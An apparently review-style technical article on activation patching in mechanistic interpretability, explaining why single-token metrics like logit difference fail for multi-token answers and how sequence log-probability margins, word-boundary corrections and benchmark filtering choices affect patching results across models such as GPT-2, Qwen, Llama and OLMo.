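# Measuring activation patching effects when answers span several tokens

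## Activation patching and its single-token metrics

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a language model produce a given answer. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a slightly different prompt and replaces one state with the corresponding saved one. If the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, the replaced state carried information that matters for the choice. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained neural networks. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

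The usual metrics for the effect of activation patching all use the model's next-token scores at a single position in the output. They work when each answer is a single token. Surnames and dates often span several tokens, and a researcher who scores them with these metrics may be measuring something other than the answer.

### Tokens, logits and circuits

A language model reads and predicts tokens, the units that a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is built from frequent strings, so common words tend to have their own token while rarer words are split into several. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an open software library, warns that adding a space at the start of a string or changing its capitals also changes how it is split. In GPT-2, the OpenAI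 model that much of this literature studies, the name Mary in the middle of a sentence is the token " Mary", which includes the space.

At every position the model outputs one raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on every token's logit. TransformerLens tests GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer version, on an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives someone some milk. The next word should be the recipient's name. The model gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. The token " John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%, slightly below " the".

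The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. A circuit is the subset of these parts that carries out a particular task. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda acknowledges that the term is fuzzy and gives one well-understood example, the circuit that completes sentences like the one about the milk with " Mary".

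### One patching experiment

The worked example in Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with " Mary". The matched prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", differs by one word and should continue with " John". Below, the original run is the run on the first prompt, and the counterfactual run is the run on the second. " Mary" is the target and " John" is the distractor. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

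The experiment then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its internal states.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits of " Mary" and " John" at the last position, the one after "to".
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again. At one chosen layer and one chosen position, replace the residual stream with the stored state from step 1, and let the later layers compute on from there.
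4. Read the same two logits at the last position and subtract: " Mary" minus " John".

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position produces a map of where a replacement changes the answer. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the effect appears at the third name in the sentence, the only word that differs between the two prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last position without appearing at the words in between. The map shows where information about the repeated name travels, but not what the model computes with it. It also doesn't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

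A researcher can also patch in the other direction, from the counterfactual run into the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching an original state into the counterfactual run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the model needs it to keep the answer. If two components must both carry the right information, restoring either one alone has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one does not break it. The examples below all patch from original to counterfactual.

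### The metrics

Step 4 used the logit difference, but researchers can also measure other quantities at the same position. The common ones are below, with GPT-2 Small's values on the milk prompt for scale. Here $a$ is the target and $b$ is the distractor.

| Metric | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $z_a - z_b$ | 2.74 |
| Log-probability | $\log P(a)$ | −0.36 |
| Probability | $P(a)$ | 0.70 |
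| Accuracy | 1 if $a$ has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v P_o(v)\log\frac{P_o(v)}{P(v)}$ | needs a second run |

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole output distribution $P$ of a run with the distribution $P_o$ of the original run. It is zero when both distributions give every token the same probability, and it grows as they become more different. It does not single out any answer.

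At a single position the logit difference is also a difference of log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log P(a) = z_a - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, and the second term is the same for every token. So it cancels:

$$\log P(a)-\log P(b)=z_a-z_b$$

For the milk prompt, the natural logarithms of 0.7007 and 0.0454 are −0.356 and −3.092, which differ by 2.74, as do the logits 18.09 and 15.35. The cancellation requires both tokens to be in the same softmax, at the same position and after the same preceding text. An answer's second token does not always meet that condition.

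Raw differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually rescale them. Let $M_o$, $M_c$ and $M_p$ be the metric in the original, counterfactual and patched runs. Normalized restoration is

$$R=\frac{M_p-M_c}{M_o-M_c}$$

A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that restores the metric to its original value scores 1. TransformerLens gives measured values for a nearly identical pair of prompts, with "shops" in place of "store". GPT-2 Small favours " Mary" by 3.337 in the original run and " John" by 3.202 in the counterfactual run, so $M_o = 3.337$, $M_c = -3.202$, and the gap is 6.539. If a patch raises the difference to 1.7, then $R = (1.7+3.202)/6.539$, or about 0.75. $R$ can fall below 0 if a patch pushes the model further towards " John" than the counterfactual run, or rise above 1 if a patch overshoots the original run.

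### The advice of the two guides

Researchers currently rely on two guides to activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reran patching experiments on several published tasks, varying the metric and how they built the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda based their guide on experience with the technique. Researchers still cite both for their metrics, as in *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses the normalized restoration formula above under the name "fraction-of-swing" recovery.

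Both guides recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda's main reason is that the residual stream is a sum of contributions from the model's components, and the logits are close to a linear function of that sum. A component's effect on the logit difference is therefore roughly the same whatever the other components contribute. This isn't true of probability, whose slope with respect to the token's own logit is $P(1-P)$, which is tiny when $P$ is near 0 or 1 and largest in between. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. A plot of probabilities therefore exaggerates the patches that fall where this slope is steep and flattens the rest. In their example, which uses GPT-2 Medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", a modest rise in logit difference around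 layer 17 appears as a jump in probability.

Log-probability works better, but it can hardly rise once the target is already the top guess. It also cannot distinguish a component that favours " Mary" over " John" from one that raises both names. The logit difference ignores the second kind of component by construction. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage because a head that boosts every name is not part of the mechanism for choosing between two of them.

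Zhang and Nanda's more serious finding about probability is that it can miss components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had earlier found two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda patched the model's heads one by one, averaging over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the counterfactual run, the target's probability averaged only 0.03. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the most negative effect possible was about −0.03, while the detection threshold was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed. The logit difference, which has no lower bound, detected both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the target's probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both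 heads. The choice of metric also changed which words of the prompt looked important when the model recalled facts.

The recommended difference metric can rise either because the target gained or because the distractor lost. The counterfactual run starts with high confidence in the distractor, so any patch that merely damages the model will tend to lower that confidence and raise the metric. Nanda gives the extreme case for symmetric prompts, in which an intervention wipes out all the logits, leaving the two names equal, and still recovers half of the gap. For the "shops" pair, a difference of zero gives $R = 3.202/6.539$, about 0.49, although the patch has carried over no information about Mary.

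Heimersheim and Nanda's remedy is to also look at the two answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for a Qwen3 model, reporting each answer's log-probability alongside the logit difference. *Test, then Route* adds a different safeguard to its other metric, which records whether the answer flips. It counts a flip only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 0.30 of the probability.

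Accuracy misses every contribution too small to change the model's top prediction, and it can give all the credit to whichever component finally changes it. It is therefore a poor metric for exploration, but Heimersheim and Nanda accept it for confirming a circuit that has already been found, where the question is whether the model still answers correctly. KL divergence suits comparisons of full outputs, but it also picks up variation unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

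### One token per answer

All of this advice assumes that each answer is one token and that the two tokens differ. Even the KL divergence, which doesn't require choosing answer tokens, compares only next-token distributions when researchers compute it at one position.

Suppose the bag goes to Marianne, and the tokenizer splits her name into " Mari" and "anne". The last position of the prompt then has a logit for " Mari" but none for " Marianne", and " Mari" could also begin Marigold or Marilyn if the tokenizer split those names at the same place. Numbers cause the second kind of failure. In one of their experiments, Zhang and Nanda used four-digit years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in half, such as 1745, which becomes "17" and "45". If the rival answer is 1732, both answers begin with "17", so the logit difference at the first answer position is zero whatever the patch does.

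Neither guide gives a rule for answers that span several tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda do not discuss them, and Zhang and Nanda kept them out of their data by using single-token names and, for arithmetic, small integers, because the tokenizer splits large ones. The TransformerLens tutorial also uses single-token names, and advises readers to avoid thinking about tokenization wherever possible while they explore.

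No newer general guide seems to have filled the gap, and papers from 2026 handle multi-token answers differently. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores multi-token country names by their first token, for consistency with the tasks' original releases. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also starts with the first token when measuring accuracy, but allows differences in spacing and capitalization and checks a three-token continuation against the full answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) rejects the first-token proxy for numbers and sums the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens.

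## Two answers that begin with the same token

In a constructed example with invented probabilities, a prompt asks for a name. The target is "Marina" and the distractor is "Marcus", which the tokenizer splits into "Mar" + "ina" and "Mar" + "cus". The shared prefix is "Mar", and the answers diverge at the second token.

In the original run, the model gives "Mar" a probability of 0.8. After "Mar", it gives "ina" 0.9 and "cus" 0.05. In the counterfactual run, "Mar" still has a probability of 0.8, but "ina" gets 0.05 and "cus" 0.9. When a researcher copies one state from the original run into the counterfactual run, the probabilities after "Mar" become 0.6 for "ina" and 0.3 for "cus".

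| | Original | Counterfactual | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mar" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "Mar" + "ina" | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Probability of "Mar" + "cus" | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| First-token logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer margin | 2.89 | −2.89 | 0.69 |

The patch raises the probability of Marina from 0.04 to 0.48, but no first-token metric detects the change. As with the years 1745 and 1732, the first-token logit difference is always zero, so its normalized restoration is 0/0. Code that avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator would return 0, which looks as if the patch had no effect.

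The first-token probability is 0.8 in all three runs, so it has no gap to restore either. In a real model the three values would differ slightly, and the formula would turn those differences into a misleading score. If the probability were 0.80 in the original run, 0.79 in the counterfactual run and 0.81 in the patched run, the formula would give a restoration of 2, which is unrelated to whether the model answers Marina or Marcus.

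The answer margin compares the whole names. In the original run, it is the natural logarithm of 0.72/0.04, or 2.89. It is −2.89 in the counterfactual run and 0.69 in the patched run, so restoration is (0.69 + 2.89)/(2.89 + 2.89), or 0.62.

### Why the shared tokens cancel

Researchers calculate the margin using teacher forcing, a technique from model training. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) defines it as having the model predict each token from the correct preceding tokens rather than from its own earlier predictions. To score any answer this way, a researcher feeds it to the model and reads the probability the model assigns to each token, whether or not the model would have written that answer itself.

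Let $x$ be the prompt, $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ the target's tokens and $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$ the distractor's. For a run $r$, which can be the original, counterfactual or patched run, the sequence log-probability of the target is

$$S_r(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_r(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})$$

$a_{<t}$ means the answer tokens before position $t$. The answer margin is $M_r=S_r(a)-S_r(b)$, and the three margins go into the usual formula for normalized restoration. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses this construction.

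Now suppose the answers share their first $k$ tokens and diverge at position $d=k+1$. At each position up to $k$, both sums contain the log-probability of the same token after the same text, so these terms cancel. At position $d$ the tokens differ but the preceding text is still the same, so both log-probabilities come from one softmax and their difference is an ordinary logit difference. What remains is

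$$M_r=z_r(a_d)-z_r(b_d)+\sum_{t>d}\log P_r(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})-\sum_{t>d}\log P_r(b_t\mid x,b_{<t})$$

For single-token answers, $d$ is 1 and both sums are empty, which leaves the standard metric. "Marina" and "Marcus" each have one token after the prefix, so their margin is the logit difference between "ina" and "cus" at the second answer position. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) averages each answer's log-probabilities instead of summing them, so the shared terms cancel only if the two answers have the same number of tokens.

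The probability of "Mar" cancels within each run, so it does not have to be the same in all three. For the same reason, the margin would still be 0.69 if the patch cut that probability from 0.8 to 0.001, although the model would then almost never write either name. Any results table should therefore report the probability of the shared prefix next to the margin, where it serves the same purpose as the probability floor in *Test, then Route*.

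### Why raw logits do not add up

Since a logit difference works at one position, it is tempting to add up the target's logits over all its positions and subtract the distractor's. The sum goes wrong after the point of divergence. *JET* (2026), which scores complete answers by teacher forcing, writes out each token's log-probability as its logit minus the logarithm of a normalizer, the denominator of the softmax at that position. Call the normalizers $Z_t(a)$ and $Z_t(b)$. Then

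$$\sum_t z(a_t)-\sum_t z(b_t)=M+\sum_{t>d}\log Z_t(a)-\sum_{t>d}\log Z_t(b)$$

At every position up to and including $d$, the two answers have the same preceding text, so their normalizers are equal and cancel. After $d$, the preceding text differs, so the normalizers need not be equal.

Summing raw logits can cause a large error. On the milk prompt, GPT-2 Small gave " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a log-probability of −0.36, so the logarithm of the normalizer was about 18.45. If logits are of that size, an answer with one more token than its rival gains about 18 points from the extra token, when a likely token should lower its score by a fraction of a point. Answers of equal length are also affected, though less obviously, because adding 5 to every logit at one position changes no probability but adds 5 to the raw sum.

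Normalized restoration doesn't fix this problem, because a patch can change the normalizers too. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adds a fixed amount to chosen tokens' logits, and the effect on a token's probability likewise depends on the text before it. Log-probabilities already include the normalizer, so they can be added across positions.

### A change in the second digit

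In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found a real case like Marina and Marcus. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick an integer from 1 to 30. The model writes 17 and 15 one digit at a time, so both begin with the token "1". Huang and Liu increased the activation of a single MLP neuron at the last position before the answer, then removed the edit before the model processed the first digit. The model still wrote "1" first, but its answer changed from 17 to 15.

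To measure the change, they forced "1" as the first answer token and subtracted the log-probability of "5" from that of "7" at the next position. The difference was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it.

An edit at one position can affect a later digit because attention at the later position uses keys and values, vectors that each layer stores for every earlier position. The edited neuron is in layer 29 of a model with layers 0 to 35 and acts after that layer's attention, so it can change only the keys and values in layers 30 to 35. When Huang and Liu restored the unedited keys and values in layers 32 and 33 of the edited run, the difference rose from −0.030 to 0.257, a normalized restoration of 0.68, and the answer returned to 17. The reverse swap, which put the edited keys and values into the unedited run, lowered the difference by about the same amount, from 0.390 to 0.104, but the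 answer stayed at 17. Counting changed answers would have detected only the first swap's effect.

This prompt can't be used to estimate how often such a switch happens, because Huang and Liu chose it for its switched answer. It also began close to a tie, with a margin of 0.390 between 17 and 15, while the median size of that margin over their eighteen prompts was 19.8.

Their analysis of all eighteen prompts gives a better idea of how much a first-token score can miss. They compared the probabilities of the thirty numbers with and without the edit, and split the KL divergence into two parts. One part came from changes in the total probability of each leading digit, and the other from changes among numbers with the same leading digit. The leading digits accounted for 40.9% of the divergence, so even a perfect measurement of the first token would have missed more than half of the change.

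The result also depends on the choice of distractor. The edit lowered the probability of 17 from 0.596 to 0.492, yet it raised the margin of 17 over 23 by 0.403, because the probability of 23 fell by a larger proportion. A margin compares only two answers, so a researcher who had picked 23 as the distractor would have concluded that the edit favoured 17.

### Running the experiment

For two answers of several tokens, the patching experiment becomes:

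1. Tokenize each prompt together with each answer. Check that adding the answer leaves the prompt's own tokens unchanged and that the original and counterfactual prompts have the same length. Find the point of divergence.
2. Run the original prompt with the target appended. Store the internal states at the prompt positions and read the log-probability of every target token. Each token's score comes from the position before it, so the last prompt position scores the first answer token.
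3. Run the original prompt with the distractor appended and compute $M_o$.
4. Run the counterfactual prompt once with each answer appended and compute $M_c$.
5. For every patch, repeat both runs of step 4, inserting the same stored state at the same layer and prompt position each time. Compute $M_p$ and the normalized restoration.

One set of stored states works for both answers. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the states at the prompt positions cannot depend on the answer that follows.

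The experiment takes 4 forward passes plus 2 for each patch, compared with 2 plus 1 for each patch when the answers are single tokens. A map of 12 layers and 15 positions has 180 patches, so it needs 364 passes instead of 182. The total computation can be much less than double, because the researcher can process each patched prompt once, keep its keys and values, and extend it separately with the few tokens of each answer.

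The maps will differ from those for single-token names, even if the model uses a similar mechanism. A patch to the residual stream after the last layer, at the last prompt position, restores the answer completely for Mary and John, since the model computes the logits directly from that state. The same patch restores nothing for Marina and Marcus, because the state determines only the prediction of "Mar" and there is no later attention layer to carry its content to the next position.

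A researcher can recover the missing part of the map by also patching the position of "Mar". Both runs have "Mar" at the same position, so the states correspond. Huang and Liu intervened in the same way at the shared "1". In the edited run, they replaced the output of one attention head in layer 33 with its output from a run in which they had restored some of the stored values. The difference between "7" and "5" rose from −0.030 to 0.123, and the model answered 17 again. Patching gets harder after the answers diverge, because the token at each position then depends on whether the researcher forces the target or the distractor.

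### The full margin or the point of divergence

It takes less compute to force only the shared prefix and measure the logit difference where the answers diverge. Both candidate tokens are scored at the same position, so each patch needs one pass, as in the single-token experiment. For Marina and Marcus, the result equals the full margin.

The two methods can disagree when an answer continues past the token where the two answers diverge. Suppose the answer is Marcella instead of Marina, and the tokenizer splits it into "Mar" + "cel" + "la". After "cel", the name could also be Marcel or Marcello. Suppose "cel" has the same probabilities that "ina" had in the three runs, and "la" follows it with probability 0.9 in the original and counterfactual runs but only 0.1 in the patched run.

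| | Original | Counterfactual | Patched | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of divergence | 2.89 | −2.89 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Full margin | 2.79 | −3.00 | −1.61 | 0.24 |

The patched model favours the target, Marcella, at the first token where the names differ, but it favours Marcus when measured by the full margin. Both results are correct, because the patch moved the model towards names that begin with "Marcel" without moving it much towards Marcella.

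If "la" had kept its probability of 0.9 in the patched run, both methods would have given 0.62. The two methods agree whenever the later tokens' total contribution to the margin is the same in all three runs, even if those tokens are not near certain. A constant contribution cancels in both the numerator and the denominator of normalized restoration.

In Huang and Liu's experiment, the complete numbers 17 and 15 had probabilities of 0.596 and 0.404 before the edit, and 0.492 and 0.507 after it. The logarithm of the ratio of 17 to 15 was 0.390 before the edit and −0.030 after it, the same to three decimals as when only the second digits are compared. This is the easiest possible case, since only the end of the number follows the second digit.

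Researchers who read less than the full answer sometimes justify this by citing the model's accuracy. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorization that uses activation patching, reads only the first answer token, partly because of an earlier finding that models predict the first tokens of names about as accurately as the full names. Similar accuracy on unpatched prompts is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that a patch affects all the tokens alike. When two answers differ from the first token, that token is their point of divergence, so reading only the first token can fail in the same way as the score that takes less compute did for Marcella.

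Another argument for the score that takes less compute is that it keeps the near-linearity that leads Heimersheim and Nanda to prefer logit differences. The later terms of the full margin, however, are plain log-probabilities and have that metric's weaknesses.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, remarks that almost all research of this kind uses tasks with a single output token, and proposes two metrics that need no distractor. The first forces the correct answer and sums the KL divergences between the unpatched and patched predictions at each answer position. It needs one pass per patch and would detect the change after "Mar", but it would also detect changes unrelated to Marina or Marcus. The second compares the probabilities of whole output sequences. It requires averaging over the continuations the model might write, which Sun notes becomes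 hard to compute for longer answers.

For a choice between two named answers, the full margin is the safer default. The passes that produce it also produce the logit difference at the point of divergence, so a researcher can record both. The logit difference alone takes less compute, so it makes sense for a first scan of many components, provided the researcher then uses the full margin to check the patches that stand out.

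### Where a name ends

Even the full margin does not account for where the answer ends. The probability of "Mar" followed by "ina" covers every text that begins with those two tokens, including "Marinara" if the tokenizer splits that word into "Mar" + "ina" + "ra". Most current tokenizers attach a space to the front of the next word, so a word's own tokens don't mark where it ends.

Oh and Schuler (2024) illustrate the consequence in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* with the sentences "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so multiplying token probabilities never gives "matron" a higher probability than "mat", even though "matron" fits the sentence far better. The products are also not valid word probabilities, because they can sum to more than 1. If a model assigns a probability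 of 1 to " mat" and then a probability of 1 to "ron", the words "mat" and "matron" each get a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

Oh and Schuler and, independently, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived essentially the same correction. Let $s_w$ be the tokens of word $w$, and let $B$ be the set of tokens that can begin a new word, together with the marker for the end of the text. Then

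$$P(w\mid x)=P(s_w\mid x)\,\frac{\sum_{v\in B}P(v\mid x,s_w)}{\sum_{v\in B}P(v\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word ends after its last token. In Pimentel and Meister's example, multiplying by it removes the probability of "marker" from that of "mark". The denominator is the probability that the last word of the prompt has ended, which the uncorrected product wrongly includes in the next word's probability. The correction applies to GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral, whose tokenizers mark the beginnings of words. A tokenizer that consistently marks the ends of words would not need it.

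The correction is simpler in an answer margin, because the denominator depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two answers. Write $E_r(a)$ for the probability that the target stops after its last token. The corrected margin is

$$M'_r=M_r+\log E_r(a)-\log E_r(b)$$

Suppose the name in the patched run of the constructed case ends after "Marina" with probability 0.5 and after "Marcus" with probability 1. The corrected margin is then the logarithm of 0.24/0.24, which is zero, instead of 0.69. If both names were equally likely to end there, the correction would change nothing. The correction needs no extra forward pass as long as the researcher feeds in the last token of each answer and reads the prediction that follows.

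The hard part is deciding what belongs in $B$. Oh and Schuler count only tokens that begin with a space. Pimentel and Meister point out that the set depends on what the researcher means by a word, and that it should include punctuation if punctuation can end one. After a prompt like "John gave the bag to", a full stop may well follow the name, and if $B$ excluded full stops, "Mary." would count as an unfinished word. For numbers, Huang and Liu required that the next token not be a digit, but under this rule the decimal point in 17.5 still counts as the end of 17.

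Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) criticize both 2024 corrections on this point in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*. A comma sits inside "1,000" but ends a word in "end, he said", so no fixed list of boundary tokens can be right everywhere. They also object that the formalism treats a word at the start of a text as a different unit from the same word after a space. This objection hardly affects an answer margin, since both answers fill the same slot. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that splitting at delimiters fails for most models with the common byte-pair tokenizers.

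Kiegeland and colleagues instead convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities over units that the researcher chooses and defines with explicit rules. One rule, for example, separates a comma only if no digit follows. The method adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the same unit, using an approximate search in practice. This also addresses a smaller problem with the answer margin, which scores only the tokenizer's standard split of a name and leaves out others, such as "M" + "arina" for Marina. For two known names at the end of a sentence, a checked list of ending tokens is probably enough. The general method is more useful when commas, apostrophes or decimal points can occur inside the answer.

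Evidence on the size of the correction comes mainly from research on reading, where word probabilities help predict how long people look at each word. Pimentel and Meister recomputed these probabilities with the correction for GPT-2 and Pythia models on four English datasets, and the fit to reading times improved only slightly. For GPT-2 Small, their measure of predictive power rose from 5.24 to 5.25 on one dataset and from 3.47 to 3.63 on another. The improvement was statistically significant across all models combined but for few of them individually, and it did not change the conclusions of the earlier studies. Oh and Schuler found a worse fit after the correction, and suspect that the two groups' results differ because they used different statistical models.

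Those averages do not rule out large effects on particular answers. Oh and Schuler expect the biggest changes next to a space that the model assigns a low probability, for example where punctuation is more likely. Answers at the end of a sentence are often in that position. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to study the models themselves, so that the probability of a target word does not include longer words that begin with it. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) instead builds word boundaries into the vocabulary, but that only helps models trained with such a vocabulary from the start.

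## Indirect-object identification with names kept to one token

Researchers who compare several models usually avoid multi-token answers. They keep only answers that are a single token in every model's tokenizer, so the ordinary logit difference works for all the models. This suits indirect-object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag, because many common English first names are single tokens.

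Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and ran it on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. They generated the IOI prompts from 43 sentence templates and 166 first names. They confirmed that every model's tokenizer gave each name one token in the sentence "I am {name}", where the name follows a space, as it does after "to" in the task. Their printed example lists the answer choices without the space, so a researcher has to add it before looking up a token's logit.

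The filter also keeps the prompts aligned. In one original prompt, Nick and John spend time at a car dealership and Nick offers someone a nail. The counterfactual prompt used to locate circuits replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", which leaves no single right answer. Since each name is one token, every other word stays at the same position.

### When the answers are numbers

The benchmark's arithmetic task consists of adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits. Llama and GPT-2 have a single token for each answer, but Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit. To measure accuracy, Mueller and colleagues had Qwen and Gemma generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits, then required an exact match. A model that would have generated another digit after that still counts as correct.

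They left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic task when locating circuits. GPT-2 got none of the additions and only 10% of the subtractions right, so Llama is the only model with arithmetic circuits in the results. The filter was meant to make the four models comparable, but these results don't allow arithmetic circuits to be compared across models.

Gemma does appear in the benchmark's other half, which tests whether part of a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. If the prompt is 17 + 25, patching in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of patches after which the complete output matches the expected answer, so it works for any number of tokens. With a method that learns which directions in the residual stream hold the carry, the best layer scored 65% in Llama and 35% in Gemma. These scores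 are hard to compare because Llama produces the answer as one token and Gemma as two or three.

### The top prediction and the choice between two names

Even with one-token names, accuracy depends on which tokens the correct name is compared with. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues report both greedy accuracy, which requires the correct name to be the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary, and ranked-choice accuracy, which compares only the two names.

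| Model | Greedy | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Llama, the largest of the four models, has the lowest greedy accuracy, yet it almost never ranks the wrong name above the correct one. On most of the prompts it fails, some other word must outrank both names. Ranked-choice accuracy ignores such words, so it is closer to the logit difference, which also ignores them.

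The choice of accuracy measure also affects which prompts remain in an experiment. In the tests for stored variables, the benchmark drops every prompt that the model answers incorrectly. Applying that rule to IOI with greedy accuracy would remove about 29% of the prompts for Llama and about 1% for Qwen, so the two models would be tested on different sets of prompts.

### Three models with the same tokens

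If models still differ when their tokens match, the way the items are tokenized cannot fully explain the difference. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made this comparison with Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that sends each token through 8 of 64 sub-networks, using about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters. Xu generated 500 IOI prompts from one template with 42 names and made sure every word was a single token in all three tokenizers.

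The method, from Xu's companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), selects a group of attention heads by what they attend to, then ablates them by replacing each head's output with its average over a batch of prompts. The group matters for the task if ablating it lowers accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. Activation patching is similar, but the replacement is a state from one matched run instead of an average.

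Xu tried four groups of heads, based on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The numbers below are percentage-point changes in top-1 accuracy, which is the same as greedy accuracy here.

| Heads ablated | What they attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token just before | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | The token that followed an earlier copy of the current token | −1 | −3 | −1 |
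| Name-mover | The right name, from the last position | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | The repeated name, from the last position | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The group of heads whose ablation lowers accuracy most differs by model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-Inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. The random controls lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points for OLMo's S-Inhibition heads and 0.5 points for OLMoE's name-movers, so removing any five heads would not explain either effect. Ablating Pythia's previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points on this task but left it unchanged on a task about years, so the drop isn't general damage. Differences between model families can therefore remain after filtering for single-token names.

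The size of the differences is less clear, because this ranking uses top-1 accuracy. OLMoE's top-1 accuracy was only 58.6% before any ablation, although it scored the right name above the other on 99.6% of prompts. A function word or punctuation mark outranked both names on about 41% of prompts.

Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads raised its top-1 accuracy by 26 points. Choosing better between the two names could account for at most 0.4 of those points, so nearly all of the improvement must come from prompts where the top prediction had been a word that wasn't a name. The 18-point loss from ablating name-movers could likewise include prompts where such a word overtook both names.

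Ablating OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads barely changed top-1 accuracy but cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating the same type of head lowered accuracy by 33 points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo, so these heads seem to matter in all three models. Xu interprets the OLMoE result to mean that name-movers determine the top prediction and S-Inhibition heads determine its lead over the other name. Xu recommends that studies report both accuracy and logit difference.

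Pythia's late layers contribute more than the table suggests. When Xu ablated Pythia's name-movers and S-Inhibition heads together, the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. Ablating the name-movers alone slightly improved accuracy. The best evidence of a difference between the model families is the previous-token row, where Pythia loses most of its accuracy and OLMo loses none.

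### Three more tasks

Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks. One asks for a year later than a given year, another asks for the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, and the third places two people in two cities and asks for the city where one of them lives. Single-token matching restricted these tasks as well. Xu had to drop years beginning with 19 because the tokenizers split earlier years after the century but do not split these that way.

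Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models share both the same most important group of heads and a similar effect size. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because some groups were defined for only one task and could not recur in another. The more meaningful comparisons are between models on the same task, and the city task looks like a counterexample. Previous-token heads matter most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 32.0 and 37.6 points respectively, which is about 41% of each model's original accuracy.

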